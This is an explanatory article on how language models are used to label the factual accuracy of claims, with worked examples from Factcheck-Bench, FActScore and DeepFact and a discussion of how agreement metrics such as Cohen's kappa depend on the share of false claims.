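# Language models as annotators of factuality: agreement with human labels and the limits it sets on benchmarks

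## Factuality labels and why language models assign them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers that contain some false statements. Researchers and developers measure how much is false with factuality benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or statements with a scoring rule. Every score depends on judgments about which statements are true. People used to make nearly all of these judgments, but since about 2023 a second language model has made many of them, often using a web search tool, while people check a sample of its judgments.

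Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. A model answered that it normally costs money and that the number to dial is 119. The number is correct, but the claim about cost is false, because the annotators found a web page stating that ambulance users in Japan pay nothing.

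A single verdict on that answer would hide either the error or the correct number. Such mixtures are common even within a sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split biographies written by ChatGPT into separate pieces of information and found an average of 4.4 per sentence, with 40% of sentences mixing supported and unsupported information. Most evaluations therefore judge individual claims. A claim is a single checkable statement taken from a longer text and reworded so that it can be understood without the rest of the text. The ambulance answer contains at least two claims: "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee" and "The number for an ambulance in Japan is 119."

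A factuality label is a verdict on a claim, a sentence or a whole document. The usual verdicts are true, false and not enough evidence, though the names vary. A claim with the third verdict may still be true. Niwa and colleagues give the example of a claim that the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was born at 21:03 on July 5, 1994, which may well be right but which the available pages did not settle. Their annotators gave this verdict to 29% of 1,913 claims. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023), a set of labelled ChatGPT answers, has only 30 undecided claims out of 661. The two sets contain different claims, but the rules probably explain some of the gap, because the Japanese annotators had to decide from at most ten preselected pages, while the Factcheck-Bench annotators could keep searching.

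A factuality label is also correct only as of a particular date. "Alice is the CEO of Company X" can be true in January and false in March, and the answers to 46% of the questions in the Japanese benchmark can change over time. Niwa and colleagues therefore record a reference time with every label.

The annotator model is the language model that assigns the labels, together with its prompts and search tools. The evaluated system is the model or fact-checker whose score depends on those labels. The reference label is the label the benchmark treats as correct. It can come from a person or a machine, and it can be wrong.

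### True of the world, or supported by a text

A claim is factual if it is true of the world, and faithful if a particular supplied text supports it. Faithfulness is normally the right test for a summary, which should not add facts from elsewhere, even true ones. For an answer to an open question, most readers care about factuality. But checking a claim against a text is much easier than checking it against the world, so benchmarks meant to measure factuality often measure faithfulness instead.

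Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define the two criteria for benchmarks that pair each question with short reference answers. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is in error if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual criterion, it is in error only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference, or a specific checkable claim that is false. Suppose the reference answer to the ambulance question is simply "It is free":

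| Answer | Faithfulness criterion | Factual criterion |
|---|---|---|
| It is free. | no error | no error |
| It is free, and the number is 110. | error | error |
| It normally incurs a fee. | error | error |
| It is free, and the number is 119. | error | no error |

(In Japan, 110 is the number for the police.) The criteria give different labels only in the last row, where the answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks. A labeller that judges answers by their faithfulness to the reference penalises a model for every such detail.

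Some published studies make the mistake of judging whether an answer is correct only by comparing it with a reference. Valjakka and colleagues point to Qiu and Miikkulainen, who counted an answer as correct when its word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and to Chen and colleagues, who used 0.5. Language models used as labellers can make the same mistake, depending on the prompt. On 900 answers with human labels, most of the models agreed more closely with the human labels when given a prompt about factual correctness than when given a faithfulness-style prompt.

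FActScore is designed to measure support. Min and colleagues held that the truth of a statement should depend on a source that users trust, and they chose Wikipedia. One biography said that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities. His Wikipedia page did not mention this, so the label was "not supported", although the donations may be real. ChatGPT's score of 58% is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. The other 42% includes facts that Wikipedia omits and facts that the annotators judged irrelevant, so it is not an error rate.

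Searching the open web narrows the gap between whether a claim is supported and whether it is true, because far more true claims have support there. Some gap remains because an annotator with a search engine still judges a claim mostly by the pages the search returned.

### Two uses for the same labels

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two uses of factuality labels in *OpenFactCheck*, a software framework for fact-checking. One is to measure a language model's error rate. The model writes answers, an annotator labels the claims in them, and the error rate is the share of claims labeled false. For example, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, a grading model with web access checked answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. The share of claims it labeled as containing an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for the older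 o3.

The other use of labels is to test fact-checkers. The claims are fixed, and each fact-checker's verdicts are scored against the labels. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, compared nine systems on four collections of claims. Rankings changed with the collection and the metric. The system that led on biomedical claims, with a score of 0.70 out of 1, fell to about 0.31 on climate claims from social media.

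Label errors that cancel out leave a model's measured error rate unchanged, but every label error makes an answer key for fact-checkers less accurate. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 20 are false, and an annotator labels 5 of the false claims true and 5 of the true claims false. The annotator still counts 20 false claims, so the model's measured error rate is correct. If the same labels are used to score fact-checkers, a flawless one scores 90%, and one that repeats the annotator's ten mistakes scores 100%. If the annotator instead labels ten false claims true and makes no other mistakes, the flawless fact-checker still scores 90%, but the model's measured error rate falls to 10%, half the real figure.

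Whether an annotator's errors cancel out is a matter of luck, and errors that cancel for one model may not cancel for another. Min and colleagues tried several automatic estimators of the FActScore. One, built on a LLaMA model that retrieved passages from Wikipedia, came within 0.1 points of the human result for PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, but overshot the human result for ChatGPT by 17.1 points. Its mistakes probably cancelled out for PerplexityAI and added up for ChatGPT, since it seems unlikely that its labels were almost perfect for one chatbot and poor for the other. Their best estimator had an error below 2%.

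The two jobs are also linked. In OpenFactCheck, people can use the fact-checker that best matches the answer key to label new language models' answers, so a mistake in the key can affect which annotator they choose.

### What human labels cost

The main reason to use language models instead of human annotators is to save time. For Factcheck-Bench, Wang and colleagues used ten annotators familiar with fact-checking, from master's students to professors. Without special software, an annotator needed about 1.5 hours for a 120-word answer and more than 4 hours for a 400-word one. The team then built a tool that proposed claims, fetched five pieces of evidence for each and replaced typing with buttons. The tool cut the time to 15–30 minutes per answer. Two people labelled each answer independently and then settled their differences, so the total working time per answer was presumably at least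 double. Much of the effort went into searching. For 222 of the 661 claims, the fetched evidence was not enough and the annotators had to look for more.

Professional annotation with a tighter procedure is faster, but not cheap. Niwa and colleagues paid a Japanese company about $14,600, or $7.50 per claim, to have three people label 1,952 claims. The work took 294 hours, or about three minutes per judgment. The annotators went through the preselected pages in order and stopped as soon as they could decide.

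Human annotators for *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, labelled roughly 350 claims an hour. That is about one every ten seconds, which can hardly leave time for a web search. Even at that pace, labelling the whole dataset would have taken about 100 hours. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled it for around $50.

Machine labelling costs more when the model has to search. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written misinformation, estimates that checking an article costs over 20 cents, even when a cheap model wrote it for a tenth of a cent. It attributes about two-thirds of the checking cost, on average, to search fees. This is still far less than $7.50 for a single claim.

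Price per label is only part of the reason for using language models. Labels on one model's answers also can't be reused for the next model, because its answers contain new claims. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for human labels. They wanted 6,500 more biographies to compare 13 further models, which would have cost $26,000, so they used their automatic estimator instead. An answer key needs labelling only once and can be used for years, at least if the facts do not change. This is probably why humans still have a larger role in labelling answer keys. The four collections that OpenFactCheck uses to test fact-checkers all have human labels, and Niwa and colleagues still paid for human work in 2026. However, some answer keys, such as *MUCH*, now have machine-made labels too.

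The annotator models changed quickly. In 2023, human labels were the standard in FActScore, while Factcheck-GPT, the pipeline that accompanied Factcheck-Bench, combined GPT-4 with Google search in a series of steps. By 2025, OpenAI was giving batches of ten claims to o3, which browses the web on its own and marks each claim true, false or unsure. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, with web search to rate claims on a five-point scale.

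### Agreement is not accuracy

People usually trust an annotator model because it agrees with human labels. OpenAI had humans independently assess claims that its GPT-5 grader had extracted, and found 75% agreement on whether they were factual. That figure alone is a poor measure of how often the grader is right. If the only labels are true and false, exactly one of the two is right wherever the grader and a person disagree. On 100 claims with 25 disagreements, the grader could be right in all 25, or the person could be, and both could be wrong on some of the other 75. So 75% agreement means only that their accuracies differ by at most 25 percentage points, without setting a minimum for either.

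OpenAI also inspected the disagreements and concluded that its grader tended to identify more factual errors correctly than the humans did. If so, human error caused part of the 25% disagreement, and a grader that agreed more closely with those people could have been worse. This is plausible, as Min and colleagues attributed 3 of the 30 "not supported" labels they re-examined to annotator mistakes. But the inspection also relied on judgment, and the system card does not say how many disagreements were inspected or how they were settled.

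Human error does not explain every disagreement between automatic and human labels. Valjakka and colleagues found that automatic labels agreed with a human annotator substantially less than two human annotators agreed with each other, partly because the automatic labels were based on faithfulness where the human labels were based on factuality. In other settings, human annotators agree less with each other. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators judging whether web evidence supported each claim gave the same label 78% of the time. A model that agrees with such labels 75% of the time might be a poor annotator or a very good one.

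Developers do not always publish details about the annotator. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model makes a factual error in conversations that users had flagged for errors, but it does not identify the annotator or give a figure for the annotator's agreement with people.

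## How a labelling pipeline works, from claim to document

Most annotator models label a long answer in steps. They split it into claims, search for evidence on each claim, judge the evidence and combine the results. A mistake at any step can make the final label wrong, and you can't tell which step failed from a single figure for agreement with people. Factcheck-GPT, a pipeline Wang and colleagues built in 2023, is old but still a good way to learn the procedure, because the team had people label the intermediate steps as well as the final verdicts, and many newer pipelines have the same basic structure.

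### One answer, step by step

Wang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a language model's answer to the question "Who is the king of Canada?" The answer began with a disclaimer about recent events, followed by the claim that Canada has no king because it is a constitutional monarchy. The other claims were that Queen Elizabeth II headed "the Republic of Canada" in 2021, reigned over "15 other Commonwealth realms", had been head of state for 20 years, was arguably the most popular monarch in Canadian history, and was in Canada's Walk of Fame, along with many other prominent people.

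The pipeline splits the answer into sentences and then splits each sentence into claims, because Wang and colleagues found that models tend to lose or invent information when they extract claims from a whole answer at once. Using the same prompt, the model also rewords each claim so that it makes sense alone. "She" becomes "Queen Elizabeth II", and "15 other Commonwealth realms" becomes "15 Commonwealth realms other than Canada", because someone who sees only the claim would not know what "other" refers to.

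The pipeline removes the disclaimer and splits the remaining four sentences into nine claims. It then filters out claims that aren't worth checking. Seven remain after it excludes the claim about the Queen's popularity, which is a matter of opinion, and the claim that many prominent people are in the Walk of Fame, which is a fact but too trivial to check.

For each of these claims, a model writes search queries and the pipeline runs them on Google. It cuts the pages it finds into short passages, ranks the passages by how closely their wording and meaning match the claim, and keeps the top five. Each passage is then labelled with its stance, which is whether it fully supports the claim, partly supports it, refutes it, or is irrelevant. If the claim is that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX, a passage that only calls him the CEO gives partial support.

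The last step in labelling is the verdict. Where passages conflict, the guidelines for human annotators are to weigh how many there are on each side and how reliable their sources are. The seven claims about Canada came out as follows:

| Claim | Stance of the five passages | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Canada is a constitutional monarchy. | 4 support, 1 irrelevant | true |
| Constitutional monarchies do not have a king. | 3 refute, 2 irrelevant | false |
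| Canada is a republic. | 5 refute | false |
| The head of Canada in 2021 was Queen Elizabeth II. | 1 supports, 2 partly support, 2 irrelevant | true |
| Elizabeth II was queen of 15 Commonwealth realms other than Canada. | 1 supports, 2 partly support, 2 irrelevant | true |
| Elizabeth II has been Canada's head of state for 20 years. | 1 partly supports, 2 refute, 2 irrelevant | false |
| Queen Elizabeth II is featured in Canada's Walk of Fame. | 5 irrelevant | false |

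The last two claims needed an extra search. None of the five passages were about the Queen and the Walk of Fame, so the verdict was "not enough evidence" until the extra search, after which it changed to false. That change is a judgment call, because failing to find a name among the honourees is good evidence only if the search reached a complete list.

Factcheck-GPT can also correct the answer by editing or deleting the false claims and merging the rest. In this example, the team correctly marked two claims for deletion, but the corrected answer still says that Canada is a republic and that the Queen is in the Walk of Fame.

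### People made the answer key

Factcheck-GPT is easy to confuse with the Factcheck-Bench dataset, whose labels come from people with automatic help. The annotators corrected claims that ChatGPT proposed, judged the passages that the search tool retrieved, and chose the verdicts. The team then ran the GPT-4 pipeline and scored its verdicts against the human ones. Factcheck-Bench is therefore not a set of GPT-4 labels, and it does not prove that GPT-4 labels are good enough for a benchmark.

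The dataset has 94 answers with 311 sentences and 678 claims. Wang and colleagues describe the answers as ChatGPT's, though according to their annotation guidelines, GPT-4 wrote some of the original batch. The annotators judged 661 claims worth checking and labelled 472 of them true, 159 false and 30 undetermined.

The team chose these ChatGPT answers as hard cases for testing fact-checkers. They started with 45 answers in which they or other users had found errors. They then took 1,091 answers to questions from Dolly, a public collection written by employees of the software company Databricks, and added only those with an automatic FActScore below 0.2, meaning that an annotator model had found support for less than a fifth of the claims. Because the team selected for errors, the 24% of claims that are false (159 of 661) is not an estimate of ChatGPT's error rate.

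The automatic filter was a poor guide to which answers contained errors. The final dataset included 25 answers to open-ended Dolly questions, and the filter had failed to find support for more than four-fifths of the claims in each, but human annotators found errors in only 8. The filter was probably better on average than this suggests, because picking the lowest scores out of a thousand also selects its worst mistakes. But without the human check, the team would have recorded a number of accurate answers as almost entirely unsupported.

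### Where errors enter

The team tested most of the individual steps with ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5 Turbo), not GPT-4. The results are therefore better evidence of where pipelines can fail than of how often current ones fail.

ChatGPT and the annotators can first differ in how they split a sentence into claims. They arrived at different numbers of claims for 66 of the 277 sentences with something to check. ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 of these and fewer in 18. In the other 211, the wording of the claims was nearly the same, but this is weak evidence of quality because the annotators had started from ChatGPT's version.

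The same text can be correctly split into different numbers of claims, because no rule sets how small a claim should be. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. It splits naturally into one claim per state, but it could be split further, down to "California exists".

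A worse error is to extract a claim that the answer doesn't make. Metropolitansky and Larson used GPT-4o to run four extraction methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot and to check whether each extracted claim followed from its source. About 99% of claims did with VeriScore and with their own method, Claimify, compared with 96.6% for SAFE, a widely used pipeline from 2024, and 89.1% for DnD. With DnD, about one label in nine would apply to something the answer did not say. GPT-4o's checks differed from the researchers' own on 5 of 80 claims, so the differences among the top three methods may not be meaningful, but the gap between them and DnD probably is.

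A reworded claim can read well alone but lack context that affects its label, which makes the problem hard to notice. Suppose an answer mentions that John Smith defended government regulation on a podcast about electric cars, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A search may turn up Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and the claim is then labelled false although the original sentence was true. To measure this, Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. Adding the context switched the verdict between supported and unsupported for about one claim in eight. This held for all four extraction methods and both search engines they tried. Some of these switches may be noise, because searches on the two versions often return different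 pages.

The step that chooses what to check can miss checkable claims or let through sentences that can't be checked. In Factcheck-Bench, ChatGPT wrongly excluded 46 of the 277 sentences that had something to check, and a pipeline that did this would never check the claims in them. Metropolitansky and Larson later ran Factcheck-GPT's sentence filter with GPT-4o on 6,490 sentences that people had sorted into verifiable and unverifiable. It recognised 96.1% of the verifiable sentences but only 56.5% of the unverifiable ones. It therefore let through many opinions and pieces of advice, which the later steps would label true or false as if they were facts.

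Search was a bigger problem. The fetched passages settled only 439 of the 661 claims, and almost two-thirds of all passages were irrelevant. Based on Wang and colleagues' counts, the passages were insufficient more often for false claims (76 of 159, or 48%) than for true ones (125 of 472, or 26%). This makes sense, because few web pages deny a false claim that only a chatbot has made.

How a pipeline labels claims without enough evidence therefore matters a lot. If it labels them true, it will miss many of the false claims, but labelling them false will cause even more mistakes, at least on this dataset, because most of them were true. The label "not enough evidence" describes the result more accurately, but someone still has to decide how to count it.

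ChatGPT's weakest step was judging the stance of the passages. The usual measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. Precision is the share of items given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of items deserving a label that get it. Averaged over the four stance labels, ChatGPT's F1 was 0.33, against 0.22 for random guessing. Merging complete and partial support into one label raised it to 0.48. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained to detect whether one text contradicts or follows from another, did slightly better at 0.51.

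Most of the disagreement came from irrelevant passages. Of the 1,002 passages that ChatGPT marked as refuting their claim, the annotators agreed on only 100 and had marked 699 as irrelevant. ChatGPT was apparently treating passages that didn't mention a fact as if they contradicted it. Verdicts based on such judgments would mark many true claims as false, though a good model can still reach the right verdict if it gives more weight to the one passage that shows whether the claim is true.

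### The GPT-4 verdicts

For the final verdict the team did test GPT-4. They compared Factcheck-GPT with several other fact-checkers, including the commercial search assistant Perplexity.ai:

| Fact-checker | False claims: precision | Recall | F1 | True claims: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-GPT | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Perplexity.ai | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
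| GPT-3.5 Turbo with web search | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Always "false" | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Recall on false claims is also called sensitivity, and recall on true claims is called specificity. Factcheck-GPT had a sensitivity of 0.80, so it caught four out of five false claims. Its specificity was 0.71, so it labelled 29% of the true claims false. Because there were many more true claims than false ones, these errors made up nearly half of its "false" labels.

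However, the rows of this table do not seem to describe the same set of claims. A fact-checker that always answers "false" has a precision equal to the share of claims that are false, which the table puts at 19%. The share behind the Factcheck-GPT row can be worked out too. If p is the share of false claims, the precision on false claims is

0.80p / (0.80p + 0.29(1 − p)).

Setting this equal to 0.52 gives p of about 0.28. Neither figure matches the 24% in the dataset. Counting the 30 undetermined claims as false gives 28.6%, which probably explains the Factcheck-GPT row, but the 19% remains unexplained. The version that Wang and colleagues published at a conference in November 2024 has the same mismatch.

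This matters because precision depends on the share of claims that are false. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a false share of 19%, Factcheck-GPT's precision on false claims would be 0.39 and its F1 would be 0.53, the same as Perplexity.ai's. The ten-point lead that made Factcheck-GPT the best fact-checker in the comparison may therefore come entirely from a different mix of claims, so it is safer to treat the two as about equally good.

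Factcheck-GPT's verdicts were not very good. If 28.6% of the claims are false, it agreed with the human verdicts on about 74% of all claims, while a labeller that called every claim true would have agreed on 71%. Such a labeller would be useless, so researchers often report statistics that discount chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa.

### From claims to sentences and documents

Readers usually want to know whether an answer is accurate, so a pipeline needs a rule for combining claim labels into a result for the sentence or document. Two are common. Under the strict rule, one false claim makes the whole sentence or document false. Under the proportional rule, which FActScore follows, the document's score is the share of its claims that are supported.

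Three of the seven claims in the answer about Canada are true, so its proportional score is 43%. But each of its four factual sentences contains at least one false claim, so under the strict rule neither the document nor any of these sentences counts as true.

A strict rule must also cover undetermined claims. Wang and colleagues count 61 of their 94 answers as containing factual errors, but only 53 contain a claim that the annotators labelled false. The other eight apparently count as wrong because they contain undetermined claims. Some newer papers set an order of priority. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a sentence is contradicted if any part of it is contradicted, otherwise inconclusive if any part is inconclusive, and supported only if every part is supported. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order.

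The strict rule magnifies the annotator's mistakes. Suppose an annotator passes each true claim with probability 0.71, as Factcheck-GPT did, and its mistakes are independent. The answers in Factcheck-Bench have about seven claims worth checking on average. An entirely true answer with seven claims passes only if all seven do, which has a probability of 0.71⁷, or about 9%, so the annotator would label about 91% of such answers false.

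A much better annotator, one that passes 97% of true claims, would pass a flawless seven-claim answer 81% of the time. To pass 95% of such answers, it would have to pass 99.3% of true claims. The pass rate falls further for longer documents. Answers in the main dataset that Wang, Du and colleagues use average about 31 sentences, and an annotator that passed each true sentence with probability 0.97 would pass a flawless answer of that length only 39% of the time.

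Meanwhile, the annotator seems to get better at catching inaccurate documents. Suppose a document has six true claims and one false one, and the annotator performs at Factcheck-GPT's rates. It labels the document false unless it misses the false claim and also passes all six true ones, so it gets the document right 97% of the time, even though it catches only 80% of false claims. In about 17% of cases it is right by accident, because it misses the real error but wrongly flags at least one true claim. A developer who measured only how many inaccurate documents the annotator caught would rate it highly, even though it labels almost every document false.

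The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic. Claims in the same answer are usually about the same topic, so if the search finds good pages for one, it is likely to find them for the others. In the extreme case where all the claims in a true answer pass or fail together, the answer would pass 71% of the time instead of 9%. Figures for single claims cannot narrow this range. That requires running the annotator on whole documents and comparing its labels with human labels for the same documents.

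The proportional rule avoids this problem. A flawless answer would score 71% on average whatever its length, which is too low but does not fall further as answers get longer. However, the score depends on how the pipeline splits the text. In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, DnD produced 27,717 claims and VeriScore 7,420, and an answer's score can change if a method splits its true sentences more finely than its false ones. The proportional rule also gives every claim the same weight. The answer about Canada gets credit for saying that the country is a constitutional monarchy, although it was wrong about the one thing the user asked. Factcheck-Bench records how important each claim is to the answer, so a weighted score would be possible.

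Agreement with people therefore has to be measured separately at each level. An annotator accurate enough to estimate the share of false claims may be very poor at identifying documents without errors. Another may catch nearly every flawed document but still be wrong about which claims are false.

One response is to split less. ElementCheck, a pipeline from Wang, Du and colleagues, checks a structurally simple sentence as a whole and breaks it into parts only if it links many facts together. On sentences from the Factcheck-Bench portion of their data, with GPT-5.1 as the model, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 70.6%, compared with 59.8% for VeriScore, which always splits sentences into claims. Factcheck-GPT's results for single claims work out to 75.5%, higher than both, although GPT-5.1 is a far stronger model than the original GPT-4. The datasets and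 labels differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but whole sentences may well be harder to judge correctly.

### Research reports

The claims in Factcheck-Bench are mostly simple facts that a single passage can confirm. AI systems now also write long research reports that combine many technical sources. Huang and colleagues tested whether the older pipelines can check these reports. Their test set has 621 sentences from 15 reports in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Experts gave each sentence a reference label of supported or unsupported, then revised the labels over several rounds after reading the verdicts of AI agents.

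They compared four pipelines that judge claims by short search results, an open-source research agent called GPT-Researcher, and their own agent, DeepFact-Eval. All of them ran on GPT-4.1, except in the last row:

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported sentences it recognised | Its "supported" verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | 67.7% |
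| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 87.9% |

About 60% of the sentences are supported, so answering "supported" every time would have matched or beaten all four search-result pipelines. They erred mainly by rejecting supported sentences. SAFE, for example, labelled only 41% of these correctly.

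Huang and colleagues attribute this to where the evidence is located. A single passage rarely states everything that a sentence in a research report does. For example, a sentence in one of their reports mentions a 2022 study of 1,509 English learners that adapted a questionnaire on engagement, and gives the questionnaire's reliability coefficient and one of the study's findings. A search result might show the abstract, with the number of participants and perhaps the finding, but the coefficient is probably in the body of the paper. A pipeline that is given only the search result finds no support for part of the sentence and tends to label the sentence "unsupported".

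DeepFact-Eval works more like a person doing a literature review. It reads the whole report to interpret the sentence, plans several searches, and retrieves and summarises whole documents. It then queries each document for details the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can search again before giving a verdict. GPT-Researcher also searches repeatedly, but it made the opposite mistake from the older pipelines and accepted nearly every sentence, including many whose sources were merely on the same topic.

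DeepFact-Eval's lead over the older pipelines is large, but part of it may come from how claim labels were combined. DeepFact-Eval gives one verdict per sentence. Factcheck-GPT and the other three label single claims, so Huang and colleagues combined their labels with the strict rule, which passes a sentence only if every claim in it passes. If each sentence had three claims, a pipeline that passed 80% of true claims would pass only 0.80³, or 51%, of true sentences, the same as Factcheck-GPT's result. Factcheck-GPT could therefore be much more accurate on single claims than its 55% accuracy on sentences suggests. The comparison probably also favours DeepFact-Eval because the verdicts that experts read while revising the reference labels included those of two versions of DeepFact-Eval. I still expect it to be the better tool for research reports, since neither effect seems big enough to explain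 a gap of 25 points or more.

 It also beat GPT-Researcher by 14 points, and the strict rule played no part in that comparison.

The better labels cost more. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 costs about $1.16 per sentence, while the older pipelines cost almost nothing. Checking ten related sentences together lowers the cost to $0.21 per sentence, but also lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

A second search aimed at what the first left unsettled can help an annotator more than simply giving it more text. Wang, Du and colleagues tested both approaches on general-interest answers with the small model GPT-4o-mini. With ten search results per sentence, it recognised only 16% of the unsupported sentences. This fell to 11% with twenty results and to 9% with passages from the full web pages, perhaps because the extra text was mostly noise. When the pipeline picked out the parts of a sentence that it could not settle,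 rewrote them as new claims and searched again, it recognised 52%, while its recall on supported sentences fell from 95% to 89%.

In this experiment the annotator was too lenient, whereas the older pipelines were too strict on research reports, although both relied on short search results. Whether an annotator is too lenient or too strict evidently depends on the model, the prompt and the kind of text as well as on the search. Developers therefore have to measure both sensitivity and specificity again when they move a pipeline to new material.

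## Measuring agreement and deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator

Developers usually publish an annotator's agreement with people as a single figure. When the only labels are true and false, that figure depends on the share of false claims the annotator misses, the share of true claims it marks as false, and the share of all claims that are false. Because the last share depends on the test set, the same annotator can get very different figures on different test sets.

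### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

With Factcheck-GPT's sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.71 in the test by Wang and colleagues, and 28% of the claims false, 1,000 claims divide up as follows:

| | People: false | People: true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator: false | 224 | 209 | 433 |
| Annotator: true | 56 | 511 | 567 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

If the human labels are correct, the annotator caught 224 of the false claims and missed 56. It passed 511 of the true claims and wrongly flagged 209.

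Raw agreement is the share of claims on which the two labels match: (224 + 511) / 1,000, or 73.5%. But many labels would match even if the annotator worked at random. Suppose it still labelled 433 claims false but picked them by lottery. It would match a human "false" on 0.433 × 0.280 = 12.1% of claims and a human "true" on 0.567 × 0.720 = 40.8%, which makes 52.9% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the annotator covers:

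κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the table above, kappa is (0.735 − 0.529) / (1 − 0.529), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a common rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong.

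### The share of false claims

Suppose the same annotator labels the answers of a more accurate model, which gets only 5% of its claims wrong. Out of 1,000 claims, the annotator catches 40 of the 50 false ones and wrongly labels 276 of the 950 true ones as false. Raw agreement hardly changes, at 71.4%, but kappa falls to 0.14, and only 13% of the claims it labels false are false. A labeller that labels every claim true without reading it agrees with people 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

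| Share of claims that are false | Raw agreement | Kappa | Raw agreement if everything is labelled true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5% | 0.51 | 50% |
| 28% | 73.5% | 0.44 | 72% |
| 5% | 71.4% | 0.14 | 95% |
| 1% | 71.1% | 0.03 | 99% |

The annotator is equally good in every row. Kappa falls because of how it depends on the share of false claims, p, and the share that the annotator labels false, q:

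κ = 2p(1 − p)J / (p + q − 2pq), where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 0.51 throughout the table. As false claims become rare, the numerator approaches zero but the denominator does not, because the annotator still flags 29% of the true claims.

Even for an excellent annotator, kappa falls as false claims become rarer. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, kappa is 0.90 when half the claims are false, 0.63 when 5% are, and 0.26 when 1% are. A fixed threshold such as 0.6 therefore makes little sense for factuality labels, since the same annotator could pass it on one model's answers and fail it on a more accurate model's.

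Researchers disagree about how well kappa works when one label is much more common than the other. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa on the grounds that it is robust to this imbalance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that the imbalance can make kappa misleadingly low, and reports raw agreement beside it. Kappa is robust in the sense that it gives no credit for always choosing the common label, but it is a poor way to compare annotators across test sets with different shares of false claims.

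*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) gives a real example from a different task. Three people labelled a set of Danish benchmark questions, choosing between two labels for each, and all three agreed on 84% of them. But Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was only 0.25, and its confidence interval included zero. These figures imply that the rarer label made up only about 8% of all labels.

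*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J itself, known as Youden's J, because it does not depend on the class balance. This makes J better for comparing annotators, but both J and kappa combine two kinds of error that can have opposite effects on a benchmark. An annotator with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.90 would get a kappa of 0.43 on the claims in the first table, almost the same as Factcheck-GPT. But it would label 21% of the claims false, while Factcheck-GPT would label 43% false. The real share is 28%, so the first annotator would make the evaluated system look better than it is, and Factcheck-GPT would make it look much worse.

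Developers should therefore report sensitivity, specificity and the share of false claims. A reader can calculate raw agreement and kappa from these three figures, but can't work out the three figures from kappa alone. Correcting a benchmark's score later requires the same figures. Sensitivity may depend on the model being evaluated, because a very accurate model's errors are probably subtler than a weak one's.

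### Several annotators and missing labels

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators who labelled the same items, and many projects don't work that way. For Factcheck-Bench, five pairs of annotators each labelled a different batch of 22 answers, so a researcher would have to calculate a separate kappa for each pair. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It starts from disagreement:

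α = 1 − D_o / D_e

The observed disagreement, D_o, is how often two annotators give the same claim different labels. The expected disagreement, D_e, is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ. Claims with only one label are excluded because there is no second label to compare.

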